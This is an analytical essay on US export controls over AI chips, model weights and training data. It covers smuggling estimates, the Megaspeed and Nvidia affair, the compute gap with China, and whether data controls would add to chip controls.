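### Why the state has a point of control

The United States can restrict chips made in Taiwan because their production depends on American technology. Under the "foreign direct product rule", it claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American software or equipment, even if they never enter the US.

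Besides TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, AI chips depend on design software from a few companies and on high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The United States restricted exports of that memory to China in December 2024. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has never received ASML's most advanced machines. It makes Huawei's AI chips with older ones, which is slower and leaves a larger share of the chips defective.

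Customers who secretly order for barred companies are a problem even in such a concentrated industry. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a component made by TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. Another Chinese company had placed the order. TSMC had reportedly made more than two million of these components.

### How many chips do smugglers move?

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. The range is wide because there are no sales figures for smuggled chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, judges that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI compute. The Institute for Progress put rented compute at 23% of China's total, which would leave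 roughly a quarter for smuggled chips, though the two estimates may count compute differently. Grunewald also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, so his newer figure is not an independent check on it.

Smuggling on this scale requires a lot of freight. An Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so moving 140,000 chips as complete servers would mean:

140,000 ÷ 8 = 17,500 servers

17,500 × 130 kg ≈ 2,300 tonnes

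Sixty terabytes of training data, by comparison, fit in a small bag. Customs officers could find the servers, but only if they opened the right containers.

Prosecutors have charged some suspected smugglers. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice departments counted six investigations and 17 defendants under the Trump administration, involving semiconductors worth billions of dollars. In November 2025, the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced the arrests of four people living in the United States in one case. Prosecutors alleged that the four used a Florida company set up as a property business to send 400 A100s to China through other countries. They said agents stopped two later shipments of newer chips.

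Four hundred chips are enough for research but far too few for a frontier training run. Partial enforcement still has some effect, because each container officers stop leaves its buyer with fewer chips. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* found in September 2026 that fines were rising while the government was doing less to teach exporters the rules.

### The Nvidia affair

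In November 2026 a scandal at Nvidia drew attention to Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. Nvidia began investigating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 8 November after he admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who had run Megaspeed until August 2025. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI and Spy Scandal* (2026), a newspaper had reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing. China denies the espionage allegations. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, but the board reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump intervened (China Money Network, *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*, 2026).

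The official record contains much less than the press coverage. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) summarises it from the government's documents. In June 2025, the month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side. When BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. No criminal charges against Megaspeed had become public by late November.

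Press figures for Megaspeed's Nvidia business vary. Grunewald cites purchases of at least $4.6 billion, while Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* alleges in a headline that 240,000 banned chips went to China. At $7.5 billion, that would be about $31,000 a chip, which is a believable price but not evidence of where the chips ended up. Megaspeed could legally rent out many chips that it could not legally send to China, and some accounts do not clearly distinguish renting from shipping. Megaspeed and Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary, Apex, is among the seven listed companies, both deny any wrongdoing.

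Newspapers also reported that the Commerce Department paused its investigation in 2025 after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators. The Commerce and Justice Departments deny this and describe the transfer to the Justice Department as a normal step after the site inspection (吳, 2026, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*).

In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of chip diversion. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had never given Alice Huang confidential information and had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. That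 leaves open whether customers diverted chips without Nvidia's knowledge.

The most troubling part of the affair for chip controls is that BIS took 17 months to follow Nvidia in cutting Megaspeed off. In that time, Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg finding described in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Some members of Congress want chips to be easier to trace and support the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop legally exported chips from being redirected to China. Nvidia has developed software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling. A text file can't be tracked this way, because anyone can copy the text without the tracking code.

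### A large gap in computers and a small one in models

China is far behind the United States in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest data centres, Huawei's in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips use more power for the same work. Rhodium Group estimates that the United States will have six times as much computing power as China in 2027 if enforcement of export controls stays as it is.

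The gap between models is much smaller. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they compare China with the United States only indirectly, although the best open models are Chinese. They also leave out the stronger models that American laboratories have not released, so the real gap is probably wider. General benchmarks may overstate the ability of models trained to do well on them, which could help explain why the gap in cybersecurity is larger.

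How large a gap between models would the difference in compute lead one to expect? Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If a country has one sixth of its rival's compute and devotes the same share of it to its largest run, it reaches any given size of run later by:

ln 6 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.1 years, or about 13 months

The measured gap is roughly a quarter to a half of that. Chinese developers may be closing the rest by concentrating their chips on fewer projects, using published research, distilling American models and finding more efficient methods. By the same formula, if stricter enforcement doubled the American lead, as Rhodium Group thinks possible, it would add ln 2 ÷ ln 5 years, or about five months, to the gap. Both results are rough because a developer's progress does not depend only on its largest training run.

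### Have the chip controls worked?

People who think the controls work point to the difference in compute and to how Chinese developers get around the controls. These developers fly data to Malaysia, rent servers through shell companies and pay smugglers, which would make little sense if domestic chips were good enough. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Supporters also argue that the early controls had many loopholes, that Chinese developers did well partly because they had bought A800s and H800s legally, and that the shortage is only now becoming serious.

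Critics of the controls point out that DeepSeek trained R1, which came close to the best American models in January 2025, on Nvidia's H800s. Nvidia had helped DeepSeek use the chips well, according to a congressman's letter described in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Critics also say that the controls gave Huawei a protected market and that the United States would have more influence if China depended on American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes a version of this argument, and Nvidia would profit if governments accepted it.

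DeepSeek's R1 is weaker evidence that chip controls fail than it seems, because it was trained on H800s, which were as fast as H100s except in their connections to other chips. R1 shows that BIS set the 2022 threshold badly. The argument about Huawei is harder to dismiss, though China was already trying to build its own chip industry before 2022.

Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. With American-sized clusters, companies that trail by a few months might have been level or ahead. The evidence best fits the view that controls limit how many large experiments Chinese laboratories can run and how many customers they can serve, but don't keep the best laboratories far from the frontier. The controls still affect who trains frontier models, because a small developer that cannot rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones has much less chance than Alibaba,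 though achieving this effect has taken four years of repeated corrections to the rules.

### Controlling model weights

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered model weights as well as chips. It created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. China's draft list later used the same threshold. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom.

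The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one, because guarding either would have achieved little. It also warned cloud companies to be suspicious if they were helping a developer from a restricted country train a model above the threshold. The developer would take the finished weights back to that country, so the cloud company might be taking part in an illegal export.

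Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Two days earlier, BIS said it would not enforce the rule and intended to rescind it, so the licence requirement for weights never took effect in practice. The rule had probably still not been rescinded a year later, since the bureau's May 2026 guidance described a policy of not enforcing it. That guidance and the November 2026 rule on remote access cover chips and computing power, not finished weights.

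Companies also impose their own limits. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. The policy restricts the use of Anthropic's models and keeps their weights on servers that Anthropic or its cloud providers control.

Once someone has the weights, moving them is even easier than moving a training corpus. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters and stores each one in a single byte:

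2 × 10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 2 terabytes

That is a tenth of a 20-terabyte drive, and a 10-gigabit line could send it in 27 minutes.

A developer has better ways to guard weights than a publisher has to guard web pages. Customers need only the model's answers, which are tiny compared with the weights, so the developer can limit how much data leaves its servers. At 10 megabits per second, copying those 2 terabytes would take more than 18 days, giving security staff time to notice. But the RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack, including bribing employees and breaking into the building.

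A single leak can undo all these precautions. Meta released its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly.

Controls on model weights affect who trains because a developer with good weights can skip most of the pre-training, as Yandex did with Qwen. The effect lasts only while the controlled model is clearly better than rivals' open models. With open models three months behind, a stolen frontier model would soon lose much of its value, although a thief could keep improving it.

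### Five inputs compared

| Input | Is it necessary for the frontier? | Can its holder withhold it? | Can anyone detect a transfer? | Is there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, in very large numbers | Yes, because few companies can make them | Often, but smugglers still succeed | Slower Chinese chips, in short supply |
| Closed model weights | No, but they save most of the training | Yes, until someone releases or steals them | Only if the developer watches its own network | Open models some months behind |
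| Expert-made data | Probably for law, finance and office work, less for programming | Partly, because a few large vendors dominate but dozens compete | Partly, through contracts and payments | In-house work, other vendors and distillation |
| Personal data | Rarely for general models, often for medical ones | Yes, if nobody has published or leaked it | Rarely | Usually records from another population |
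| Public web text | Yes | No | No | Hardly needed, because copies are everywhere |

Chips come out best, but the table understates their advantage, because enforcement against goods can be partial. Suppose officials stop 80% of attempts to evade a control. A smuggler who tries to send ten equal shipments of chips gets two of them through on average, and the buyer has a fifth of what it wanted. Someone who sends ten copies of a dataset needs only one to arrive. If the attempts are independent, the chance of that is:

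1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, or 89%

Once data has been transferred, the buyer has all of it, and the same is true of weights. Expert-made data is a partial exception. Old tasks lose their value as models improve, so cutting off new ones has a lasting effect.

### Do data controls add anything to chip controls?

Chip controls make data controls on pre-training text even less useful. Under the square-root rule for data and compute, a developer with one sixth of its rivals' compute can make good use of about 41% as many tokens (√(1/6) ≈ 0.41). A chip shortage therefore reduces the demand for text, and a government that took away some of that text would be restricting something the developer already had in surplus.

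Restrictions on personal data have no noticeable added effect on general models either. For medical models, any effect would have to come from the data control alone, because many of them need so little compute that chip controls hardly affect them.

The case is stronger for expert-made data. A laboratory with plenty of chips can test thousands of doubtful tasks and discard most of them. A Chinese laboratory cannot easily spare the computing time, so good tasks are worth more to it than to an American laboratory with the same staff, and a ban on selling them would do more damage while chips were scarce. The delays from the two controls can overlap, though. A laboratory that has to wait five months for chips and three months for better tasks can build the tasks while it waits for the chips, and may lose five months instead of eight.

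This also limits how far a vendor ban could replace chip controls. If Huawei made enough good chips, or Washington let Nvidia sell enough of its chips to China, Chinese developers could generate and test far more of their own tasks and would need American vendors' data less.

Officials also have limited time. CNAS noted in 2025 that BIS had a single export control officer covering Southeast Asia and Australia. Searching for datasets on hard drives would take officers away from looking for containers full of servers, which they have at least some chance of finding. Checking the contracts of a few large American data vendors would take relatively little time, and officials would do most of it in the United States.
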